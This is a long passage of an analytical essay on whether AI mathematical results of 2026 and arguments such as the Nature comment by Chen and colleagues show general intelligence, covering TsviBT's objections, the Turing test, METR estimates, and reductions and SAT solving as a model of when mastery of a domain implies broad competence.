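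FrontierMath problems have definite answers that a computer can check, so they do not test Nesov's point about vague marking. A contest called First Proof came closer to testing it. Entrants in February 2026 had a week to get AI models to answer ten research-level questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). OpenAI tried all ten. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that the problems required complete arguments in specialised fields, and that the correctness of such arguments is hard to establish without expert review.

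In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about the unit-distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. OpenAI described the system as a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics. If Nesov's argument is right, we would expect this kind of result. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. A model produced the arguments, and people helped prepare the manuscripts. Anthropic and Google also reported advances, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

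OpenAI's largest release, on 6 October 2026, contained 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledged that results without a Lean proof might contain errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable and some to contain mistakes, possibly serious ones.

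Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve, which the company said numbered in the thousands. Without that list, outsiders can't tell what kinds of mathematics the model fails at, so they can't judge how far its ability extends. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the questions itself, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. If so, it may have tended to pose questions it could answer. But posing worthwhile questions is also part of mathematics, and olympiads don't test it.

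The most ambitious claims concern the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems with a million-dollar prize for each. In September OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the question of whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reported that OpenAI's solution seemed eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which the company denied. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof did not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thought the Lean version was probably a real solution.

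On 26 October OpenAI claimed three more results. One extended the Kakeya conjecture, about the space a thin needle needs to turn around, to any number of dimensions. Another disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) noted the next day that independent examination was still under way. The third concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI claimed to have proved only that the theory exists as sound mathematics, while the corresponding prize problem also requires a proof that it has a "mass gap", which rules out massless particles.

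OpenAI gave the Yang–Mills material to five physicists for review. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain that a computer can check whether a Lean proof is valid, but people must decide whether the theorem is the one announced. They found the original formal theorem slightly too weak, so they devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that the submission did not properly credit earlier work. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objected that the official statement of the prize problem excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless it comes with further results, which OpenAI had not supplied.

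The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement, called the proof a "very important milestone" in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. He said it followed Tadeusz Balaban's programme from the 1980s, and that ten mathematicians like Balaban could have finished the work by the 1990s. He knew of no such groundwork for the mass gap and guessed that a proof was far off. This distinction fits Nesov's concession that the hardest problems require ideas that take a long time to develop. But his forecast is one expert's guess, and experts have often underestimated what AI can do in mathematics.

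Nearly all of these results are in mathematics. If they hold up, they support Nesov's view that the methods would carry over from contest problems to research problems, but his larger claim was about technical work in general. Evidence for that claim was less favourable in early 2026. *AGI is Here*, a LessWrong post from February, argued that the newest models qualified as "minimum viable AGI". One commenter, who was impressed by the same models, bet that they would not be good enough outside code and mathematics, citing abstract work with poor feedback as an example of their weakness. Yet the olympiad results were supposed to have shown that vague marking was an obstacle the methods could overcome.

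### The argument in Nature

A broader argument treats mathematics as one piece of evidence among many. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment in *Nature*, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen concluded that current language models have general intelligence by reasonable standards. They started from a common informal definition, the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do".

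Chen and colleagues argue that we already know how to recognise general intelligence, because we do it with people. We decide that a colleague understands her job by listening to her and watching her solve problems, not by looking inside her head. The evidence accumulates without any single decisive test. We also don't expect people to be perfect or able to do everything. A judge who misremembers a date and can't do long division is still generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues ask critics to apply the same standard to machines.

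The authors sort the evidence into three levels, which Erika Johnson summarises for the University of California. The first is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The second, expert level includes olympiad gold medals, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. The authors argue that the best models have reached the first two levels, and that this is more than we ask of most people.

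This argument avoids some weaknesses of the five-line argument. It does not depend on mathematics being a general domain, and a model that failed at some tasks could still qualify. But it assumes that the same behaviour is equally good evidence of intelligence in a machine and in a person. Many philosophers who commented on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* rejected either that assumption or the argument's use of its definition.

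### Whether the same evidence counts equally

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, raised the familiar worry about lookup tables and denied that treating machines differently is a bias. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple in a grocery was grown on a tree, but not once she learns that a factory has been making convincing imitations. He argued that we should likewise consider everything we know about how a machine came to behave as it does.

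Chen and colleagues could accept most of this. Their argument depends on good answers being strong evidence of intelligence, and strong evidence can be fallible. The best reply to the apple example is to look for behaviour that the imitation would be unlikely to produce. If the worry is that a model repeats what people have already written, a correct proof of something nobody had proved is much better evidence than fluent conversation. Chen and colleagues therefore have a better reply to Maudlin after the mathematics of 2026 than they had when they published. Maudlin told another commenter that no performance could persuade him by itself. He sounds like the sceptic Nesov had in mind, but he would still consider evidence about how the machine works.

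In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) argued that we do not need to infer intelligence, because the known mechanism by which language models generate text already explains what they do. He would require evidence of behaviour that this mechanism could not fully explain. That standard seems impossible to meet, since a computer's mechanism fully explains everything it does. The same is presumably true of brains, yet a full account of a mathematician's neurons would not show that she had failed to understand her proof.

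### Which tasks and what definition

Daniel Story, another commenter, noticed that the authors shift their definition. They begin with what humans can do, but when critics mention tasks that need a body, the authors call the demand anthropocentric. Story wrote that a disembodied alien might well be intelligent but could not do everything on the authors' own list. The authors' best reply is that moving one's limbs is not a cognitive task, or that "almost all" allows for a few exceptions. Either reply would be consistent, but it would mean choosing a narrower standard, and accusing the critics of bias would then be out of place.

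*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, identifies a similar slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The term AGI has acquired meanings beyond general intelligence in a machine, including OpenAI's economic one. Readers who accept the argument about general intelligence could easily take it to establish AGI in these other senses too. Chen and colleagues can avoid this by sticking to their definition, although a headline about AGI will still lead some readers to expect a machine that can take over most jobs.

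Will Conner objected on grounds of agency, suggesting that a generally intelligent system must transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. Chen and colleagues had already argued that the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a source of accurate answers, would be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked. Conner thought this argument was hasty and accused them of switching between "intelligence" and "general intelligence". They have a fair answer to the charge of switching, because their imagined oracle could answer *any* question and so would be very broad. Their answer on transfer and adaptation is weaker. A consultant who never starts a project uninvited can be generally competent, but we would doubt her intelligence if she couldn't cope whenever a project changed unexpectedly.

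### Errors and learning

Chen and colleagues compared the models' false statements with human false memories. Elisa Freschi, who studies Indian philosophy, replied that "hallucination" is an equivocal word here, because models make quite different mistakes from people. This difference weakens the analogy with humans, though it does not rule out intelligence. Colour-blind people, on a small scale, also make different mistakes from other people and are still intelligent. But we can infer a lot from a person's success at a hard problem partly because we know which mistakes such people rarely make. Another commenter added that a professor can usually say where her knowledge runs out, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. The blank answer to the sixth olympiad problem is a counterexample, but only one.

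Freschi also argued that children learn language from far fewer examples than models do. The authors had replied that a chess master who needed ten years to learn the game is as good as one who needed a single year. That is true of chess skill, but on a definition like Chollet's, the speed of learning is part of intelligence, so the person who needed one year has shown more of it. The reply is therefore a better defense of language models' general competence than of their general intelligence.

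In a separate response, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued that high test scores show little about how a system copes with novelty. They said the original idea of AGI required flexibility and reliable performance in new situations, and that recent writers had weakened it. They were unimpressed by AI proofs of open problems from Erdős's list, since some had remained open only because few people had tried them, and the proofs mostly recombined existing techniques. The unit-distance problem was not obscure, however; it was among the best known in its field. The objection about recombination may still apply to much of the later work, including the Yang–Mills proof. But most human mathematicians also spend their careers recombining known techniques, and Chen and colleagues would ask why we should expect more of a machine.

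Kenny Easwaran questioned an assumption that the authors and most of their other critics shared, that humans have general intelligence and a machine might have it too. He thought people were confusing human intelligence with Turing's universal computer, which can run any program. He was willing to call humans more general than thermostats or bacteria, but he thought some animals and artificial systems differ from us so much that neither side is more general. The authors can answer the first part of his objection by saying that they never required universality, only a rough overlap with human abilities. But if he is right about the second part, a model could be better than people at research mathematics and worse at running a household, and there would be no fact about whether it had reached the human level.

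## The case against inferring general ability from partial success

In his objection to the argument from mathematics, TsviBT accepts that anyone who can do everything in a general domain is generally capable, and perhaps generally intelligent too, provided we can rule out something like a lookup table. But a system that can do only half the things in the domain might be generally competent with some gaps, or it might be competent only in a sub-domain.

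A score of 50% on a French exam is ambiguous in the same way. One candidate's right answers are scattered through the paper, so she probably knows some French of every kind. Another candidate learned his French from menus, and got every question about food right and everything else wrong. People can discuss anything in French, but we can't infer from that what the second candidate can discuss.

TsviBT thought the phrase "general domain" leads people to skip asking which part of mathematics a success came from. Once they agree that mathematics is general, success in any part of it sounds like general success. He told Nesov that making this inference through an unstated premise was "poisoning your mind". That was harsh, since Nesov's claim was about training methods, but the complaint does apply to the five-line argument.

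### Weak members of strong categories

TsviBT had already made a broader version of the same point in his 2023 essay on when AGI might arrive. He argued that most members of a category are not its most powerful members, so a working example of an ingredient such as memory or continual learning may have little of the power that people had in mind when they named it. He was replying to a common argument that AI lacks only one such ingredient and that AGI will follow once researchers supply it. People who argue this way conclude that the obstacle has gone when a paper describes some form of the ingredient.

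The main example is self-play. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program from 2017, became better than any human at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The method is attractive because the supply of games never runs out and the opponent improves as the player does. One can also describe evolution, which produced human intelligence, as a kind of self-play, since animals compete with others of their own species. But this similarity and AlphaZero's success at three games don't show that its designers were close to building a general intelligence.

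TsviBT doubts this inference. He thinks self-play in evolution and childhood is much richer and contains more structural ideas than a program's play against a copy of itself. Two children playing shop invent the goods, prices and rules, and change them when they get bored, whereas AlphaZero could not change the rules of chess.

He compares the reasoning to the "politician's syllogism", a joke from the British sitcom *Yes, Prime Minister*: we must do something, this is something, therefore we must do this. "Something" refers first to the measure that would solve the problem, and then to any measure the politician has available.

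The argument shows only that a shared name is poor evidence that two methods are equally powerful. A particular form of self-play might still be powerful enough, but showing this would require examining how it works or what it can do.

### The broken inference

When a person says certain things about category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, we can usually infer that she has other abilities too. She can probably recognise the same structures in an unfamiliar setting and work out what would change if we dropped one of their defining properties. TsviBT calls this a "broken inference" for language models, because a model can produce the same sentences without having those abilities.

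He attributes this to developers optimising models for tasks that are short, easy to score and well represented in the training data. Much of the work that reveals understanding takes a long time, is hard to score and leaves few examples to learn from. People therefore see much more of the behaviour that training can produce without understanding than of the behaviour that would show whether a model understands.

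Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, described such an experience in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), his debate with TsviBT, who expects AGI much later than he does. Demski had used a language model as an interactive textbook on category theory and found no flaw in its explanations. But it made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the same knowledge in a slightly new way. He had not yet tried this with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

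Demski's example is out of date, because models that prove new theorems can evidently apply mathematical knowledge in ways no textbook describes. Fluent mathematics is therefore better evidence of mathematical ability than it was. TsviBT's explanation gives us less reason to expect the same improvement in fields where work is hard to check.

### The missing update

When people see a language model do something impressive, they raise their estimate of its general intelligence. TsviBT thinks they are right to do so, but that they should also lower their estimate of how much general intelligence the task required, which they often fail to do.

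Suppose some villagers are 70% sure that only a doctor can set a broken leg. They think there is a 10% chance that a newcomer to the village is a doctor, and that a doctor would certainly succeed. They also think that if a doctor isn't needed, an untrained person would succeed half the time. The newcomer then sets a leg.

Before the event, the chance of success was 0.1 (he is a doctor) plus 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 (he is not, and the job doesn't need one), or 0.235. His success therefore raises the probability that he is a doctor from 10% to 0.1 / 0.235, or about 43%, and lowers the probability that only doctors can set legs from 70% to 0.07 / 0.235, or about 30%. If a second newcomer sets a leg the following week, the same calculation gives only a 24% chance that she is a doctor. Villagers who had not revised their view of whether the job needs a doctor would wrongly put that chance at about 43%.

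Demski agreed that something like this had happened to him. He had expected machines that converse so fluently to have much more "actual understanding" than they turned out to have. But he offered another explanation, that the missing abilities may arrive later. The first aeroplanes were crude too, and anyone who imagined regular passenger flights was wrong only about when they would begin.

### Chess

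People eventually revised their view of what success at chess shows about general ability. In *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They considered chess the most intellectual of games, so they expected a machine that played it well to reveal a lot about thought.

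In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could beat everyone would be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, could play chess and nothing else, not even draughts. It examined about 200 million positions a second on custom chips and scored them by rules its engineers had tuned with strong players' help. Hofstadter had already changed his mind the year before, when an earlier version won a single game against Kasparov. "I used to think chess required thought," he told the New York Times. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, because a machine can play chess without the thinking a person needs.

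Chess differs from TsviBT's case of the half-finished domain because Deep Blue could play the whole game, at a standard no human could reliably match. The mistake was to think that chess was a general domain. Strong human players need memory, planning and years of study, and people had assumed that a machine would need the same.

Deep Blue is a warning against inferring breadth from one skill, but it is weak evidence about language models, which have already shown many skills. It was obvious within minutes that Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas a language model can write a sonnet, explain a tax form and correct a program. Demski argued that on any scale from narrow to general, there would be a very large gap between language models and every earlier kind of AI.

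### The Turing test

Conversation seems closer to a general domain than chess, because it has no fixed set of moves. Turing wrote in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that an interrogator could use questions and answers to bring in almost any field of human endeavour. His sample questions ask for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the sum of two five-digit numbers and a move in a chess endgame. He predicted that within about fifty years, a machine would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes.

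Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran the test with modern models in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). The 284 participants were undergraduates and paid volunteers from an online panel. In each round, an interrogator spent five minutes exchanging typed messages with a person and a program at the same time, then decided which was the person. An interrogator who guessed at random would mistake the program for the person half the time.

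The researchers told some of the models to adopt the persona of a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With this persona, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed, as interrogators chose it over the real person in 73% of rounds. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56%, which was not reliably different from chance. Without the persona, the figures fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for Llama.

Two other systems, tested without the persona, served as baselines. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns people's statements back into questions, fooled interrogators in 23% of rounds, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in 21%. GPT-4o could write working software and discuss organic chemistry, so a test on which it scores about the same as ELIZA is not measuring general competence. Likewise, telling GPT-4.5 to be shy did not add to its knowledge of the world.

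Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as a measure of how human-like a system seems. They treat a pass, which might have seemed decisive seventy-five years earlier, as one of many pieces of evidence about intelligence. Even Chen and colleagues, who think current models have general intelligence, put adequate conversation at the lowest of their three levels of evidence.

The result fits TsviBT's objection well. Turing thought the test was broad because an interrogator *could* ask about anything. The typical game in this study had only eight messages, and most interrogators spent them on small talk about hobbies or their day. GPT-4.5 therefore succeeded at brief chat with a stranger, which is only one part of conversation. A day-long test with a panel of specialists would cover far more, so passing it would be better evidence of general ability.

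### Can anything satisfy the sceptic?

Anyone can repeat this objection after each new success, so it is reasonable to ask what would satisfy TsviBT. He concedes that doing everything in a general domain would be enough, but he doesn't say how much less would suffice, and no human can do everything in mathematics either.

TsviBT's forecasts are less absolute than his language. He put the chance that the research under way at AI companies would lead to AGI by 2030 at under 4%. Demski started at 50% to 60% for roughly the same period and finished at about 30%. TsviBT said he would also have disagreed with 15%, but would not have found it so strange. He wanted to know what Demski had seen that justified a probability above 50%.

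TsviBT thinks language models lack the ability to get ideas "originarily", which means working them out for oneself instead of copying them. In his account, children mostly form the concept of a chair on their own and then learn that other people call it "chair", while language models get the concept from text people have written. An idea can be originary without being new to the world, as when a child works out for herself that subtraction undoes addition.

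Demski replied by citing an experiment in which Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. The model could sometimes write out the function's code. TsviBT was not impressed, because he thought the model had attached a label to mental elements it already had, and that acquiring such elements was the important part.

Demski felt that this was like "god-of-the-gaps" arguing. In theology, the phrase describes people who credit God with whatever science has not yet explained, so God's role shrinks with each discovery. Demski worried that sceptics similarly define creativity as whatever AI can't do yet. Nesov gave a similar warning about always suspecting an obstacle that nobody can observe.

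The charge is only partly fair, because TsviBT's standard was clear enough for Demski, his opponent, to apply. A commenter later brought up AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to a program and a computer keeps the changes that score best. It had found a way to multiply certain matrices in fewer steps. Demski said he had taken it as obvious that this would not meet TsviBT's standard. If an opponent can predict which results will fail to persuade someone, that person is probably not inventing excuses afterwards.

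TsviBT wrote in 2023 that he would think AGI was substantially nearer if a model produced new concepts as good as a human scientist's, and about as often, in a field that needed them. But he has had trouble making this test precise. He once suggested removing every mention of angular momentum from a model's training data and seeing whether the model could learn to answer questions about the idea from examples. When a commenter later said that near-future models could probably do something like this, TsviBT replied that he would not be very surprised, and that his example was less clear than he had thought.

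When another commenter asked whether AI solutions to open mathematical problems had changed his mind, he answered "very little". He said he would be surprised, even alarmed, if mathematicians began taking lots of concepts from models' reasoning and building theories on them. But he added that "interesting new concept" might itself turn out to be a poor category, and that a machine might be able to find many such concepts without much general intelligence.

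Chess shows that this can happen, so the qualification is justified, but it also means that TsviBT could see his own test succeed and not change his estimate. Appealing to the missing update carries the same risk, because someone who explains every success entirely by how easy the task was will never learn anything about the machine. In the village example, setting the leg still made it much more likely that the first newcomer was a doctor. TsviBT could address this by saying in advance how much a given result would change his estimate.

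He resists precise tests partly because benchmarks, the standard sets of problems developers use to compare models, tend to contain short tasks of a similar form with clear answers, and he thinks general intelligence shows itself outside such tasks. He also points out that we rely on judgements we could never turn into a bet, as when a jury decides what a defendant intended. But a jury hears both sides before it decides, and it has to reach a verdict.

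### The forecasts by late 2026

One sceptic in the discussion thought TsviBT had overlooked the strongest argument, that language models were very bad at acting over long periods. When Anthropic's Claude ran a small vending-machine business, it made decisions that the commenter thought a high-school student would have avoided. The commenter would accept short timelines if models could manage realistic software tasks that take a person 8 to 16 hours.

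By that standard, the commenter should probably have conceded within a year. The research organisation METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable. One could still argue that METR's tasks are tidier than real work.

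TsviBT had not accepted this test. He said he would not be very surprised if AI soon drove cars or managed vending machines, because he expected AI to gain such skills through further training without becoming generally intelligent. Long software tasks are therefore stronger evidence against the commenter's position than against TsviBT's.

TsviBT forecast that in the next few years language models probably would not, on their own, do insightful science or come up with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians. He also forecast that they probably would not match the models of the time if trained on 300 times less data, though he later thought the figure should have been 1,000 or 3,000.

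Recent results have challenged the forecast about concepts the most. In May 2026, after OpenAI's model disproved the unit-distance conjecture, the mathematician Daniel Litt called it the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths*. The Fields medalist Tim Gowers called it a milestone. The ten results that followed in August concerned problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each but had not said how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success.

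These are results, though, and TsviBT's forecast was about concepts. A closer case is a proof by GPT-5.4 Pro, another OpenAI model, of a 1966 conjecture about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as 6, 10 and 15. Since 1935, mathematicians working on such questions had switched from analysis to probability early in their arguments, and the model found a way to avoid that step. Jared Lichtman, who had worked on the problem for years, compared the proof to a chess opening that players had overlooked because of human taste and convention. He, Terence Tao and others then developed the method and used it to settle several related conjectures.

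Mathematicians found that idea interesting and built on it, which is close to what TsviBT had said probably wouldn't happen. But this is one idea, and his forecast was about "many". People also chose the problem and did much of the work of extending the method. A few more cases like it would make his first forecast look wrong.

On the data forecast, Demski cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a child encounters. Some entries had matched GPT-2, from 2019. TsviBT replied that this was still much worse than current models. Demski thought that small budgets explained the difference, and that a well-funded attempt might reach GPT-4's level. Neither point settles the forecast, which requires a model trained on far less data to match the best models of 2025. TsviBT had said that training a small model to imitate a large one would not count, because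 the small model would still depend on the large model's data.

Whether models do insightful science depends on what counts as insight, but we can at least ask whether people are discovering things faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compared public records in several fields up to August. Discovery had accelerated sharply for software vulnerabilities and somewhat for mathematical results, but not dramatically for better solutions to optimisation problems. METR called these observations very loose and noted that AI companies might be keeping some discoveries private.

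This uneven record fits TsviBT's view that success in some kinds of technical work need not bring success in the rest, but it fits his explanation less well. He attributes the models' strengths to training on tasks with clear scores. Optimisation problems usually have an exact score for every attempt, so he should have expected rapid progress on them.

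## When mastery of a domain implies general competence

TsviBT accepts that anyone who can do everything in a general domain is generally capable. Whether he is right depends on how the domain's problems relate to tasks outside it. Someone who has mastered trigonometry, unlike someone who has mastered crosswords, can use that skill to navigate a ship, because other people have worked out how to calculate a ship's position with it.

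### The valid inference

Let *D* be a domain and *T* a set of tasks outside it. The inference from mastery of *D* to competence at *T* is valid under three conditions:

1. Every task in *T* translates into a problem in *D*, and the solution translates back.
2. The translation is cheap and leaves the hard part of the task to *D*.
3. The system solves every problem in *D* within a stated budget.

The system can then do every task in *T*, given someone or something to translate. If *T* is broad enough, the system and its translator together have general competence.

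Suppose a phone company has to assign frequencies to its masts so that any two masts that could interfere with each other use different frequencies. An engineer draws a dot for each mast and a line between any two that could interfere. The task is then to colour the dots, with one colour per frequency, so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. A person who can quickly solve any such puzzle can assign the frequencies without knowing what a radio is, as long as the engineer draws the diagram and translates the colours back into frequencies.

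The conditions are adapted from computer science. *Towards a Framework for Comparing the Complexity of Robotic Tasks* (2022) defines problem A as reducible to problem B if we can solve A by consulting a black box that answers any instance of B. This definition doesn't limit the work done between consultations, so computer scientists usually add that this work must be quick.

Without that limit, any domain can look general. A doctor could "translate" every diagnosis into the problem of reading a slip of paper aloud. She examines the patient, writes "measles" on the slip and hands it to a child, who reads it out. The child can master this task without knowing any medicine, because the doctor has already made the diagnosis.

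More often the translator does only part of the work, but the hard part. A farmer whose lambs are dying might suspect the feed, a parasite or copper in the water. Once she suspects copper, a statistician can test the idea with a routine calculation. Mastering statistics would not have led her to suspect copper.

Translation takes a lot of work even between problems that are already mathematical. Pan, An and Liu (2026), in *Problem Reductions at Scale*, used AI coding agents to build a library of 265 translations among 190 types of hard problem in about three months. A well-known catalogue already described over 300 such problems, but the largest earlier runnable library covered fewer than 20. The agents wrote the code, while people chose which translations to add and checked that the methods were correct. People did the checking because Pan and colleagues thought that models could not yet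 reason well enough to do it. The mathematical results later in 2026 weaken that reason, but someone still has to know which translations users need.

A translation that is quick to compute can also make a problem much bigger. One in the library turns a logical formula into a network with one point for each appearance of a variable. If variables appear 3,000 times, the network has 3,000 points and up to 4.5 million lines between them. A solver that handles any network of a few hundred points within its budget may therefore be unable to handle even fairly small formulas.

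Without a resource limit, a system could qualify just by trying every possible answer. The limit has to cover storage as well as time, or a lookup table would qualify.

Even when all three conditions hold, mastery of *D* implies general competence, not general intelligence. Someone in 1850 who listed every task in the British economy could not have included debugging software, and nobody could have checked whether debugging translates into arithmetic. We could add "learning whatever domains people invent later" to *T*, but then we would have to show that such learning translates into *D*. If *D* already includes learning unfamiliar domains, mastery of it does imply general intelligence, but only because we put the conclusion into the description of *D*.

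### Half of a domain

The inference fails if the system can solve many but not all of the problems in *D*. Suppose *D* contains 1,000 types of problem, of which the system can solve 500, and each of the 200 tasks in *T* translates into a different type. The system can do every task if all 200 types are among the 500 it can solve, and none if they are all among the other 500. If the 200 types are a random sample of the 1,000, it can do about 100 of the tasks, and would rarely manage fewer than 80 or more than 120.

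The figure is 500 out of 1,000 in all three cases, so we can't tell from it which case we are in. We would need to know which types the system solves and which types the tasks fall into.

Real jobs often need more than one type of problem. If a task needs ten types, drawn independently, a system that solves half of all types can do it with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Higher rates of success make a large difference:

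| Share of types the system solves | Expected successes, 200 tasks needing one type | Expected successes, 200 tasks needing ten types |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 180 | 70 |
| 99% | 198 | 181 |

A system whose score on the simple tasks rises from 50% to 90% goes from almost never finishing the complex ones to finishing a third of them. Someone who tested it only on the simple tasks would have thought it fairly competent all along.

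The assumption of independence is probably too pessimistic. The types that a single job requires tend to be related, so a system that can solve one of them is more likely to solve the rest. In the extreme case, where a system can solve either all ten of the types a job requires or none of them, a system that solves half of all types would complete half of the complex tasks. The share completed would be higher still if a person noticed failed steps and did them herself.

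### Satisfiability

Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true, is a real domain into which a huge range of tasks translates. In 1971, Stephen Cook proved that a computer can quickly translate any problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed answers a computer can check quickly, into SAT. Computer scientists call a problem in NP with this property NP-complete.

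A program that could quickly solve every SAT problem could also find any formal mathematical proof of reasonable length, as well as the best school timetable. A computer can quickly check a formal proof, so searching for a proof of a given length is a problem in NP, and every problem in NP can be translated into SAT. The program still could not do everything. Nobody knows how to make a computer check whether a joke is funny, so writing jokes does not translate into SAT.

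SAT solvers have had great but partial success. *On Tackling the Limits of Resolution in SAT Solving* (Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva, 2017) reports that in the early 1990s they could not handle more than a few hundred variables. They now routinely solve formulas from chip verification, software analysis and planning that have millions of variables.

But the same programs fail on some tiny formulas. One family describes putting each pigeon in its own hole when there is one more pigeon than there are holes. With 21 pigeons and 20 holes, the formula needs only 420 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. A person can see by counting that it has no solution. Yet Ignatiev and colleagues reported that nearly all modern solvers of the standard kind could not prove this even for a fairly small number of pigeons.

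This happens because of how the solvers work. A standard solver picks a value for one variable and follows the consequences until some condition fails. It then adds a new condition that rules out the choices that caused the failure. Each new condition follows from earlier ones by a rule called resolution. For example, resolution derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A, or C". Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of any resolution proof of the pigeonhole formulas must grow exponentially with the number of pigeons. His theorem covers only resolution, so it would stand even if OpenAI's claim to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds up.

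Rewording the problem can make it easy. Ignatiev and colleagues restated the pigeonhole formulas so that the solver had to satisfy as many conditions as possible instead of all of them. They proved that the number of steps then grows only moderately with the number of pigeons, and their experiments were consistent with this. One of the same methods needs exponentially many steps on the original wording. So even when a task can be translated into a domain, whether the system can solve it may depend on the translation.

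A different method of reasoning can also help. *Extending CDCL to disjunctions of parity equations* (Beame and Sun, 2026) presents a solver that can reason about whether a total is odd or even. It was tested on a version of the puzzle in which every pigeon gets exactly one hole and every hole exactly one pigeon. With 21 pigeons and 20 holes, the number of pairs would have to be both odd and even, so there is no solution. The solver's running time grew slowly on these formulas, while every other solver tested scaled poorly. However, the same argument would not work for 22 pigeons and 20 holes, since both numbers are even, so a new method may solve one problem in a domain and still leave a very similar one unsolved.

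Nobody fully understands why the industrial formulas are so much easier. Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026), in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, review decades of attempts to explain it and conclude that there is still no rigorous account of which real-world formulas the standard solvers can handle. Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016), in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure*, proved that many random formulas whose variables form clusters with few links between them require exponentially long resolution proofs. A popular explanation for why industrial formulas are easier had been that they divide into such clusters. Success on industrial formulas therefore does not carry over even to artificial ones designed to resemble them.

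### AI-complete problems

AI researchers call a task "AI-complete" if they think only a machine with general intelligence could do it. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with "NP-complete", and Erik Mueller used it in his 1987 doctoral dissertation. The usual examples were understanding language, computer vision and coping with unexpected events in the real world.

The analogy between AI-completeness and NP-completeness is loose. Cook gave a method for translating any problem in NP into SAT, so his claim is a theorem. People who call vision AI-complete have usually not offered a method for translating other tasks into vision. They make the claim because they find it hard to imagine how a machine could see well without being generally intelligent, which is how many people once felt about chess.

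Problems from other domains, though, are easy to turn into vision problems. Someone can photograph an exam paper in any subject and ask a system what belongs in the blank spaces. This takes almost no effort and leaves the system to solve the whole problem. A system that could answer every question about every photograph would have to know law, chemistry and Latin, so complete mastery of vision in this sense would imply very wide competence.

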